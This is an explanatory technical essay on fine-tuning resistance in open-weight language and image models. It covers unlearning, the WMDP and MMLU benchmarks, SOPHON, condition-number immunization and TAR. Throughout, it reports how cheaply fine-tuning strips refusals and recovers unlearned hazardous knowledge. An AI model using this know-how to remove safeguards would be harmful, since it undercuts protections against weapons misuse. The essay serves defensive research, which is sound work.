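# Fine-tuning resistance in AI models and its cost in usefulness

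## What fine-tuning resistance is and how it can cost usefulness

Fine-tuning resistance is the degree to which a released AI model keeps a safeguard, or stays unable to do something, after other people train it further. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of such a model may want it to be no help in making a biological weapon but still useful to a hospital that fine-tunes it on its own records. It is not yet settled whether one model can do both, or how much usefulness the developer would have to give up.

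The relevant dangers fall into a few hazard domains, which are subjects that law or safety policy singles out because of their potential for severe harm. The main ones are biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyber offence. Topic-specific resistance is fine-tuning resistance that covers only one of these subjects and still allows other training.

### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

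A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights, runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Most of the model's abilities come from this stage, which also uses most of the money.

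Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the new data. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase in the loss and η sets the step size. The update rule is the same whether the dataset contains medical notes or weapons protocols, which is the main reason it is hard to block harmful fine-tuning without also hindering useful fine-tuning.

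Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. Training low-rank adapters is cheaper because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small added set. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter adds the product of two thin matrices that together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Individuals can therefore afford to fine-tune large models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Lermen and colleagues, who used adapters to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large chat model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

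A company that keeps its weights private has other protections. Because it runs the model on its own machines, it can screen requests, filter answers, keep logs and close accounts. These protections are outside the model, so they only affect people who have to use it through the company. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access rules cannot apply to weights that are already accessible, and that a user who runs the model directly faces no controls on inputs or outputs. A developer may release a content filter with the weights, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such filters as trivial to disable and notes that open models spread irreversibly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, so the main concern is the few who are highly motivated.

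Closed models share this weakness when the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, but the provider has more ways to manage it. Qi and colleagues compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own service with ten examples, for less than $0.20. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) relies on this experiment and concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental vulnerability untouched. The experiment does show that the vulnerability is general, but not that it is equally hard to manage in open and closed models. Rosati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* that a provider that carries out the fine-tuning controls the whole training pipeline. It can therefore filter the data and monitor the result, whereas once the weights are public, any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves.

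### Refusing and not knowing

A safeguard in the weights may work by refusal or by ignorance. Developers usually rely on refusal, training a finished model to decline harmful requests. This training leaves the information in the model and changes only when the model reveals it. An ignorant model lacks the information, either because the developer used unlearning (training a finished model to lose or suppress specified knowledge) or removed the relevant documents before pretraining, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did.

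Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals, because it doesn't have to teach the model any new facts. In the early evidence reviewed by Rosati and colleagues, Yang and colleagues needed 100 question-and-answer pairs to remove refusals from eight different models. On GPT-4's fine-tuning service, as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, were enough. A hospital fine-tuning a model on harmless data could therefore weaken its refusals without intending to. One explanation in the same review is Jain and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning forms a superficial wrapper around deeper capabilities, so later training on almost anything may disturb that wrapper. Some people also want models without refusals. In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched for "uncensored" on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, and found 267 results, many of them apparently meant for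 fiction and role-play.

Ignorance should be harder to reverse, because someone has to find the missing material and train the model on it, and that work should grow with the amount missing. However, it is hard to tell whether a model is ignorant or only behaves as if it were. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied an unlearning method to several models and then tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would break the safeguard succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but after unlearning it still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, though, its score on hacking questions recovered. They state that the method does not protect models with public weights.

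The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning tends to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art unlearning methods. Those examples could not have taught a model virology, so the model must still have had that knowledge. The framework adds that even when knowledge is truly removed, a model that learns well from its prompt can pick it up again from documents the user pastes in.

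### Three costs, and a model made of noise

Fine-tuning resistance is easy to achieve if the model doesn't have to be useful. A developer could replace every weight with random noise before releasing the model. It would then have no hazardous knowledge, and an attacker could add any only by pretraining a model from scratch. The released model would resist every attacker who couldn't afford that, but it would also be useless. A claim of fine-tuning resistance therefore means little without a measure of the model's usefulness.

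Fine-tuning resistance can make a model less useful in three ways. The protected model may lose general capability, meaning its performance on subjects outside the hazard domain before anyone modifies it. It may lose neighbouring knowledge, the legitimate knowledge close to the hazard, such as ordinary virology or defensive computer security. Or it may lose trainability, so that it answers as well as before but no longer improves readily when somebody fine-tunes it on a harmless task. The noise model loses all three completely. Real defences reduce them in different proportions, and a defence that seems to barely affect one can greatly reduce another.

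*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) catalogues research questions whose answers would help governments and companies govern AI. One question, listed under modification-resistant models, is how to make a model resist fine-tuning for malicious tasks "while still allowing for benign fine-tuning", which customers commonly use to customise language models. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues argue that a solution would make open release possible in more cases. Some candidate methods, such as TAR (by Tamirisa and colleagues), are meant to increase the computation needed for harmful fine-tuning, while others are meant to make the model learn poorly from harmful data. They regard the robustness of both kinds as unproven. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100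 examples could reverse the resistance techniques then available, although filtering the pretraining data looked more robust.

### Four conditions for a successful defence

Rosati and colleagues wrote their paper partly because they worried that researchers would announce defences that worked only by ruining the model. They call a model "immunized" if it meets conditions of resistance, stability, generalization and trainability.

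Resistance has a formal statement. Let M′[t] be the defended model after an attacker has trained it for t steps on a harmful dataset D. Let f be some measure of how harmful its output is, and φ the highest value that the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires

f(M′[t], D) ≤ φ for every t in T,

where T is the range of training steps open to the attacker. The definition is meant to hold for an unlimited number of steps. Weak resistance requires only that the attacker need many steps to get past φ, and the defender tries to make that number as large as possible, ideally larger than the attacker can pay for. Almost any practical defence aims at the weak version. It follows that a report of resistance is incomplete without the number of steps, the amount of data and the range of settings that the testers tried.

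Stability requires the defended model to score about as well as the original on a reference dataset of harmless material before any attack. Generalization requires a defence built with one set of harmful examples to hold against a different set from the same domain and, more ambitiously, against examples from another domain, because the defender will not have the attacker's data. Trainability requires the defended model to reach the same performance on a harmless task as the undefended one, in nearly the same number of training steps.

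In the paper's small demonstration, Llama 2-Chat 7B, a smaller relative of the Meta model above, refused most of a set of harmful questions, and GPT-4 rated its answers 1.22 on average on a five-point scale of harmfulness. That figure served as the threshold φ. Rosati and colleagues then trained the model to do badly on harmful answers and simulated an attack. After 75 steps of harmful training, the score was still 1.22. Before the attack, the protected model still predicted ordinary English text about as well as the original, but it could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured records. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a working defence. The attack was short, the result depended on the learning rate, and the attacked model stayed under the threshold because its answers had become strings of disconnected words.

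Trainability is nevertheless optional in their scheme, because a defence without it still protects against harmful fine-tuning. That reasoning holds if protection is the only goal, but they acknowledge that people with innocent purposes would come under pressure to undo the defence just to train the model. A locked model, altered so that fine-tuning on any task fails or becomes impractical, could also meet every mandatory condition. Meeting those conditions therefore doesn't show that a model can resist fine-tuning on chosen hazards and stay adaptable elsewhere, so reduced trainability has to be counted as a loss of usefulness like the others. No condition specifically covers neighbouring knowledge. Stability covers it only if the tester includes subjects such as virology or computer security in the reference dataset.

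### WMDP and MMLU

Most experiments in this field measure hazard and usefulness with two multiple-choice tests. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose published version has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 questions over 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. A good defence should lower a model's WMDP score and leave its MMLU score unchanged. The unlearning paper *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, still uses both tests.

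Both tests offer four options per question, so a model that knows nothing would score 25% on average by guessing. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of s% means that it knows roughly (s − 25)/75 of the answers. For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues report that untrained online workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, and they estimate that experts would score 89.8%.

The unlearning results in the preprint of Li and colleagues' paper show how the tests work together. The figures are the percentages of questions that two open-weight chat models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, answered correctly before anyone tried to fine-tune the knowledge back in.

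| Test | Zephyr-7B, original | Zephyr-7B, unlearned | Yi-34B, original | Yi-34B, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU, college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

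By the formula above, Zephyr-7B's knowledge of the hazardous biology answers fell from about 54% to about 6%, while its overall MMLU score fell by only a point and a half. However, its virology score fell by 29.5 points to 22.9%, which is indistinguishable from the 25% expected by chance on a test this size. The MMLU average hides this loss almost completely. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a fall that large in one of them would lower the average by only about half a point. A defence can therefore remove a model's knowledge of a whole legitimate discipline close to the hazard and still leave it with a good MMLU score, so knowledge of neighbouring subjects needs to be reported separately.

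WMDP is a deliberate proxy for weapons knowledge, because publishing a direct test would help attackers. Question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, and experts removed whatever they judged sensitive. Some evidence supports using this proxy. On 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive, both models scored about as they did on the public set, before and after unlearning. A low score probably means that the model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. Multiple-choice questions also miss hazards that appear only when a model carries out a long task from start to finish, and Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

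MMLU has comparable gaps as a measure of usefulness. Picking one of four answers does not test whether a model can write a usable report, hold a long conversation or repair a program, and any of these abilities could deteriorate without changing the score. Scores also have little room to rise, since GPT-4 already scored 83.4% in Li and colleagues' comparison. Neither test involves any training, so a model could keep exactly the same MMLU score and be impossible to fine-tune. Measuring trainability takes a separate experiment that trains the protected model on a harmless task it does badly at first and compares its progress with that of the original.

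## Blocking one task in small models, and when that is possible in principle

Some of the clearest experiments on topic-specific resistance use models small enough that researchers could attack them hundreds of times during training. Henderson and colleagues proposed task blocking in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). The developer of a foundation model, meaning a general model that other people adapt to their own purposes, trains it to resist adaptation to a named harmful task while staying good at the tasks the developer wants. The paper's subtitle refers to increasing the costs of harmful use, which corresponds to weak resistance in Rosati and colleagues' sense.

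### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary training improves the current model, but the developer here cares about how the model will behave after an attacker fine-tunes it. A model that scores at chance on the harmful task can do very well on it after fifty steps of fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues therefore run the attack themselves during training, using two nested loops.

The inner loop stands in for the attacker. It copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for K steps:

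φ₀ = θ, and φₖ = φₖ₋₁ − η∇L_harm(φₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, K.

The outer loop does the developer's work. It measures how well the attacked copy performs the harmful task, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would end badly and the wanted task would not suffer. In simplified form, it lowers

L_keep(θ) − λ·L_harm(φ_K),

where φ_K depends on θ, and λ sets how much performance on the wanted task the developer will trade for resistance. The program then throws the copy away and attacks the updated weights afresh. After many rounds, θ should sit somewhere from which K steps of harmful training lead nowhere useful. The technique comes from meta-learning, which normally looks for starting weights that make new tasks quick to learn. Task blocking reverses the sign for one task.

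Each outer step must account for how a small change in θ would alter all K steps that follow, and calculating this exactly requires second derivatives of the loss. This takes a lot of compute, so simulated attacks tend to be short, while a real attacker can train for as long as their budget allows.

Henderson and colleagues tried the scheme on BERT-tiny, a small version of Google's BERT language model with a few million weights. They blocked the task of identifying a person's gender from a short biography and kept the task of classifying the person's profession. The protected model largely resisted fine-tuning for gender identification and still classified professions well. This is a reasonable small version of a dual-use problem, since both tasks use the same text. However, they measured retained performance only on profession classification and did not test whether the model could still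 learn other desired tasks.

### SOPHON and the price of starting again

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to image models and attacked the protected models much harder. They counted the defence as successful if fine-tuning the protected model worked no better than training a new one from scratch. This is a useful standard because an attacker can always ignore the released model and train a new one, so no defence can achieve more. If fine-tuning the protected model beat training from scratch but fell short of fine-tuning the original, they counted the attacker as partly successful.

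Their main model was CAFormer, an image classifier with 53.9 million weights, which they first trained on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes that are fairly easy to classify. They then protected it against fine-tuning on one other dataset at a time. Each simulated attack ran for 50 steps, with learning rates and batch sizes drawn at random from commonly used ranges, and sometimes with the last layer reset. To test the defence, they split the blocked dataset in two, built the defence with one half and gave the attacker the other.

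The outer loop did not work until Deng and colleagues changed the loss function. Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, whose gradient grows as the predictions get worse. Maximising that loss therefore leads to larger and larger steps, and in their trials the training diverged or produced invalid numbers. They replaced it with losses whose gradients shrink as the predictions get worse. One of them, inverse cross-entropy, is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so minimising it drives p towards zero. Another, which needs no labels, pushes the model to spread its probability evenly over every class.

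The choice between these losses affects how selectively a task can be blocked. Deng and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to stop a model from classifying faces by race. Inverse cross-entropy uses the race labels, so it can block that task without suppressing other classification tasks on the same faces. The label-free loss suppresses all of them.

The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly. The three middle columns show accuracy on the blocked dataset after 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and the last column shows accuracy on ImageNette before any attack. Every blocked dataset has ten classes, so random guessing scores about 10%.

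| Blocked dataset | New model trained from scratch | Original model, fine-tuned | Protected model, fine-tuned | Protected model on ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 | 96.2 |
| CINIC-10 (an enlarged CIFAR-10) | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 | 97.6 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 97.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 | 97.6 |
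| SVHN (house numbers) | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 | 97.8 |

On CIFAR-10, those 20 epochs amounted to 5,000 updates and raised the protected model's accuracy only from 10.0% to 14.3%. The 19.6% on SVHN is roughly what a model would score by always answering with the most common digit. By this measure, the attacker would do better to train a new model from scratch. Protection can only take away the advantage that pretraining gave, and the size of that advantage depends on the task. Losing the pretrained model lowers the attacker's accuracy by 22 points on CIFAR-10 but by only half a point on MNIST, because a new model learns to read digits almost as well without pretraining.

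The loss in general capability looks small. CAFormer classified 99.6% of ImageNette's test images correctly before protection, and protection lowered that by 1.8 to 3.4 points. But ImageNette has only 500 test images, of which the original model misclassified 2 and the protected ones between 11 and 19. Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room to meet both goals. Across five architectures, from 9.6 to 53.9 million weights, the larger protected models mostly scored higher on ImageNette, but so did their unprotected versions, and the drop stayed between 3.4 and 4.2 points.

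The defence also worked on an image generator. Deng and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, on small everyday images and blocked it from learning faces. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on faces, its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch. Its error on the original images rose slightly, from 0.478 to 0.500.

The defence was weaker against some optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes of weight. With two common optimisers, the protected classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 10%. With three others, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, it rose to between 22% and 56% after 20 epochs and was still rising. Deng and colleagues ran those three for another 30 epochs, and average accuracy reached 49.8%, 75.6% and 78.8%. Two of the three therefore ended well above a model trained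 from scratch. The defence's simulated attacks had already used one of these three optimisers, so the length of the attack is a likelier explanation than an unfamiliar optimiser. The simulated attacks lasted 50 steps, and the full attack lasted about 12,500.

Deng and colleagues estimate that these attackers put in about ten times the effort of training from scratch and gained 10 to 13 points over it. That is a real obstacle and fits the definition of weak resistance. It also shows how much the headline figure of 14.3% depends on when the testers stopped.

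None of their tests measures whether the protected classifier can still learn a harmless new task through fine-tuning. Every number in the table could therefore have come from a locked model, which later sections discuss.

### Why a language model is a harder case

In these experiments, each task is a dataset with its own labels, so the developer can tell harmful training from harmless training by the dataset the attacker uses. A language model, however, learns chemistry, law and poetry with the same weights, and the hazardous knowledge is loosely bounded and not defined by any single dataset. Its developer would have to block a subject using examples that the attacker will probably never use. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) examines whether defences of this kind stop harmful adaptation itself or only the procedure their designers anticipated.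 In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the attackers used the other half of the defender's dataset, which is about as close to the anticipated procedure as an attack can get.

A general language model also has more abilities to preserve than these small models. BERT-tiny had to keep classifying professions and CAFormer had to keep recognising ten kinds of object, so a developer could check each model's retained task completely. Nobody can list everything a general language model does for its users, let alone everything they may want to teach it.

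Rosati and colleagues' review showed that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's refusals, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds that the similarity of the data did not predict the damage. This evidence suggests that intuition about which tasks are far apart is a poor guide to what happens inside a language model, although it works tolerably well for images of digits and dogs.

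A defence that forced attackers to train from scratch would be much more useful for a large language model than for an image classifier. An attacker who gives up on a CAFormer model protected by SOPHON loses little, because training one from scratch on CIFAR-10 is a small job. Having to pretrain a large language model from scratch would stop most attackers. Deng and colleagues do not claim that SOPHON would force them to do this, and they describe extending it to language and other fields as future work.

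### The condition number

The experiments show that selective protection can work on some pairs of tasks without explaining which pairs. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, worked out an answer for a simple case. Their attacker takes a released model, keeps its layers fixed and trains only a new final layer on top, a method called linear probing. The fixed part is a feature map θ, a matrix that turns each input into a list of features. If X holds the attacker's inputs, Y the desired outputs and w the weights of the new layer, the attacker minimises

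‖Xθw − Y‖².

The speed of this training depends on curvature, which the Hessian describes. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and here, apart from a constant factor, it equals

H(θ) = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX.

Zheng and colleagues call K the data covariance. It measures how much each input feature varies and how the features vary together. The developer can't change the attacker's data, and so can't change K, but does choose θ and can use it to reshape the curvature the attacker will face.

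The condition number κ is the ratio of the Hessian's largest singular value to its smallest, or of the loss's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. When κ = 1, the loss is shaped like a round bowl, and the steepest downhill direction points straight at the minimum. When κ = 100, it is shaped like a long, narrow valley. Steps must then be small to avoid overshooting and climbing the opposite side, so progress along the valley floor is slow.

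Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized when it meets three requirements. Linear probing on the harmful task must have a much larger condition number with the protected feature map than with the raw inputs. On the harmless task, the condition number must be no larger than with the raw inputs. The model must also still perform about as well on the task it was originally trained for. This definition therefore requires trainability, which Rosati and colleagues treat as optional, but only on one harmless task, the one the developer trained the model on.

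If θ is invertible, a linear model can always meet the last requirement, because the final layer can compensate exactly for whatever θ does. The attacker can compensate in the same way, so the best harmful predictor remains exactly as good as it was, and protection only makes it take longer to reach.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose each input has two features and the developer's map is θ = diag(1, 0.1), which leaves the first feature unchanged and shrinks the second to a tenth of its size. In the harmless data the second feature varies ten times as widely as the first, so K is diag(1, 100). In the harmful data both vary equally, so K is diag(1, 1). Since θ multiplies K on both sides, it divides K's second entry by 100.

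| Task | Curvature without the map | κ | Curvature with the map | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | diag(1, 100) | 100 | diag(1, 1) | 1 |
| Harmful | diag(1, 1) | 1 | diag(1, 0.01) | 100 |

The map reverses which task has features of unequal scale. It shrinks an oversized feature in the harmless data to the scale of the other feature, and shrinks a normal feature in the harmful data to a tenth of its size. The attacker's final layer then needs a weight ten times as large on the harmful data's shrunken feature but receives a gradient a tenth as large, so it learns in that direction a hundred times more slowly.

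To turn this into training steps, suppose the attacker uses plain gradient descent with the best possible fixed step size, 2/(σ_max + σ_min). In the worst case each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the excess loss, meaning the loss above its minimum, by the square of that. With κ = 1 the factor is zero, and the attacker finishes in a single step. With κ = 100 the factor is 99/101, so cutting the excess loss a hundredfold takes t steps, where

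(99/101)²ᵗ = 1/100, which gives t = ln 100 / (2 ln(101/99)) ≈ 115.

The harmful task now takes about 115 steps instead of one, and the harmless task takes one instead of about 115. When the condition number κ is large, the slower task takes roughly 1.15κ steps, so the slowdown is proportional to κ. This is helpful but not overwhelming. If the $200 cost of removing Llama 2-Chat 70B's safety training grew in the same proportion, a twentyfold rise in κ would raise it to about $4,000.

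The calculation also shows a weakness in the argument from κ. Zheng and colleagues rely on a standard result that after t steps the squared distance to the optimum is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. For κ = 100, this bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction only after about 458 steps, four times as many as the attacker needs with the best step size. The bound sets a minimum speed for training but no maximum, which is one reason Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, call a large condition number necessary but not sufficient for slow training.

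### Results on houses, digits and photographs

Zheng and colleagues turned the definition into a training method with three loss terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the original task. The second penalises the gap between the largest squared singular value of the harmless Hessian and the average one, which makes that curvature more even across directions. The third penalises a harmful Hessian whose smallest squared singular value is close to the average, which makes that curvature less even. They prove that a small enough step on either curvature term alone moves the condition number of its Hessian in the intended direction. The proof does not cover all three terms together, so their balance has to be tuned.

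Their score is the factor by which the harmful task's condition number changed, divided by the same factor for the harmless task. In the two-feature example, this is 100 divided by 0.01, or 10,000. They ran linear experiments on house sales and on pairs of tasks built from handwritten digits. With the house sales, predicting plot size was the harmless task and predicting price was the harmful one. They then tried two image networks, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), both already trained on the large ImageNet collection. For these networks, the harmful tasks were recognising car models and guessing the country where a photograph was taken.

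| Experiment | Harmful condition number multiplied by | Harmless condition number multiplied by | Accuracy on ImageNet, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, linear | 18.9 | 0.05 | – |
| Digits, linear, average of 90 pairs | 6.3 | 0.15 | – |
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2 → 62.4 |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2 → 65.0 |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8 → 82.8 |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8 → 83.2 |

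In every row the harmful task became harder and the harmless task easier, as the definition requires. In a comparison run on the house data, Zheng and colleagues used only the term that raises the harmful task's condition number. That number rose 90-fold, far more than with the full method, but the harmless task's condition number rose 72-fold, so the model resisted harmless fine-tuning as well.

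Their combined score is a ratio that measures selectivity, so a method can score high while adding little resistance. Another method they tested on the house data reached a ratio of about 93 but made the harmful task only 1.5 times harder. Nearly all of the score came from making the harmless task easier. Resistance depends on how much harder the harmful task becomes, and for ResNet18 a factor of 2.4 or 3.3 would barely inconvenience anyone.

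ResNet18 lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet, a serious loss for so little resistance, while ViT gained about one point. Immunization itself probably contributed little to ViT's gain, because most of the comparison methods also raised its accuracy, including some that failed to protect it. The gain may come from more training on ImageNet.

The attacker trained only the final layer of each network. When Zheng and colleagues ran this attack on the car photographs, their protected models learned most slowly. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune the feature map too, and the theory treats that map as fixed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only linear feature maps and linear probing.

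### When the two tasks look alike

If both tasks in the two-feature example have covariance diag(1, 1), the map diag(1, 0.1) raises both condition numbers from 1 to 100, so the user with a harmless purpose needs 115 steps, as does the attacker. If both covariances are diag(1, 100), the same map lowers both condition numbers from 100 to 1 and helps both users equally. No choice of θ can make the condition number much larger for one task without also raising it for the other, because equal covariances give equal Hessians under any map.

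Zheng and colleagues describe this limit in terms of angles. They observe that if the principal directions of the two covariances line up in the same order, no θ can both maximise the harmful condition number and minimise the harmless one. This is too strict a test of whether useful protection exists. For example, if the covariances are diag(1, 100) for the harmless data and diag(1, 2) for the harmful data, their directions line up perfectly, but θ = diag(1, 0.1) still lowers the harmless condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 2 to 50.

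A short calculation gives the exact limit. For every direction in the space of inputs, divide the harmful data's variation by the harmless data's, and let μ be the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. An invertible map changes which direction the final layer sees where, but it multiplies both variations in a direction by the same amount and so leaves their ratio alone. It follows that

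κ_harmful ≤ μ · κ_harmless

for every invertible θ. In the worked example the ratios run from 1/100 to 1, so μ = 100, and the map diag(1, 0.1) achieves the whole of it. With identical covariances μ = 1. The developer can't create selectivity by clever design of the map, only use whatever difference the two datasets already contain.

The covariance K depends only on the inputs, so two tasks that assign different labels to the same inputs have the same Hessian under linear probing, even if the feature map is a deep network. Gender and profession, predicted from the same biographies, are such a pair, yet Henderson and colleagues blocked one and kept the other. Their result is consistent with the linear theory because they required the model to keep a skill it already had, whereas the theory concerns how fast someone could train a new final layer. A network can also discard the information that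 one label depends on, which an invertible map cannot do. For such pairs, the theory rules out slowing harmful training while leaving harmless training fast.

This result is unwelcome for hazard domains, but it is only suggestive, because language models are not linear and attackers don't limit themselves to the last layer. Text about weapons-relevant virology probably resembles ordinary virology far more than it resembles contract law. A defence that reshapes curvature to block fine-tuning on the weapons-relevant text should therefore be hard to build without also impeding fine-tuning on ordinary virology, though fine-tuning on contract law should be easy to spare.

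## Training a language model to resist relearning hazardous knowledge

Henderson et al. and Deng et al. trained small models against simulated attackers. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi et al. (2024) applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), is meant to suppress a finished model's knowledge of one hazard domain so that later fine-tuning can't restore it. They made separate models for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and another meant to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning.

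They assumed the attacker has the weights and a limited budget. In their first release, in August 2024, they treated 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps as a reasonable limit. They did not try to stop an attacker who could pay for a large share of the compute used in the original pretraining.

### Scrambling the hazardous text first

TAR begins with an unlearning method called Random Mapping. When a language model reads text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and the later layers work from those numbers. Random Mapping assigns each token a fixed random vector r. It then trains the model so that, on hazardous text, the hidden representation h points along r in every layer. The loss is

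1 − |h·r| / (‖h‖‖r‖),

which is zero when the two line up. A further term, the ordinary next-token loss on harmless text, is there to stop the rest of the model from deteriorating.

Random Mapping hides hazardous knowledge but does little to stop a model from relearning it. With this step alone, the biology model scored 27.3% on WMDP's biology questions, close to guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, it scored 61.6% on average, compared with 70.5% for the original model.

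### Simulated attacks of 64 steps

The next stage supplies the resistance, using the two nested loops described for task blocking. The inner loop attacks for 64 steps, and the outer loop runs for 750 rounds. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six attackers, which differed in their data and learning rate. The full objective is to minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

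where E is the average over simulated attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when an attack has failed, and L_retain is low when the model still handles harmless text well. The two λ values set how much each goal counts.

The exact gradient of this objective is impractical to calculate for a model with eight billion weights. TAR writes the attacked weights as θ + δ and treats δ, the change made by the attack, as a constant. TAR can then calculate the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones. This avoids second derivatives but ignores any effect of θ on δ.

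Tamirisa and colleagues also saved computation by reusing each attack. The weights after 4, 8 or 12 steps of a 64-step attack are the results of shorter attacks, so one run provides attacks of many lengths. Training still took eight high-end graphics processors for a model that is small by current standards, and they list scaling to larger models as an open problem.

### Why entropy worked better than negated cross-entropy

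The attacker trains the model to lower its cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. This is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The obvious choice for L_TR is the same loss with the sign reversed, so that the defender raises cross-entropy, but Deng and colleagues had already found that this made image models diverge.

Tamirisa and colleagues put a limit on the loss to prevent this, but the model learned to make the attacker's loss jump at the very start of the attack. The loss was low again a few steps later, so an attacker could have succeeded just by continuing to train.

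They got better results with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. With this loss, the defender wants the attacked model to have no idea what comes next, whereas negated cross-entropy rewards it for being confidently wrong. By the end of training, entropy was high at every step of the simulated attacks, not only the first few.

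The resistance lasted beyond the 64 steps used in training. In one test of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss on hazardous biology text never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. The same attack on a model protected by LLMU, another unlearning method, reduced the loss to the level of recovered knowledge in under 20 steps. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 made the loss plateau at a higher level and for longer, so a developer could apparently increase resistance by using more computation.

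The retain loss has two parts. One is the ordinary next-token loss on harmless text. The other is the squared distance between the model's hidden representations of that text and those of a reference copy saved before the adversarial training. Penalizing this distance discourages changes to how the model processes harmless material. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1.

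### What the model lost and what the attackers recovered

The table gives the final results as percentages of questions answered correctly. General knowledge is the score on MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard, before any attack. The hazard scores come from WMDP, and the last column is the average over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other domains. The researchers ran each attack three times, for 500 steps each time.

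| Hazard domain | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, TAR | Hazard score, original | Hazard score, TAR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 28.6 |

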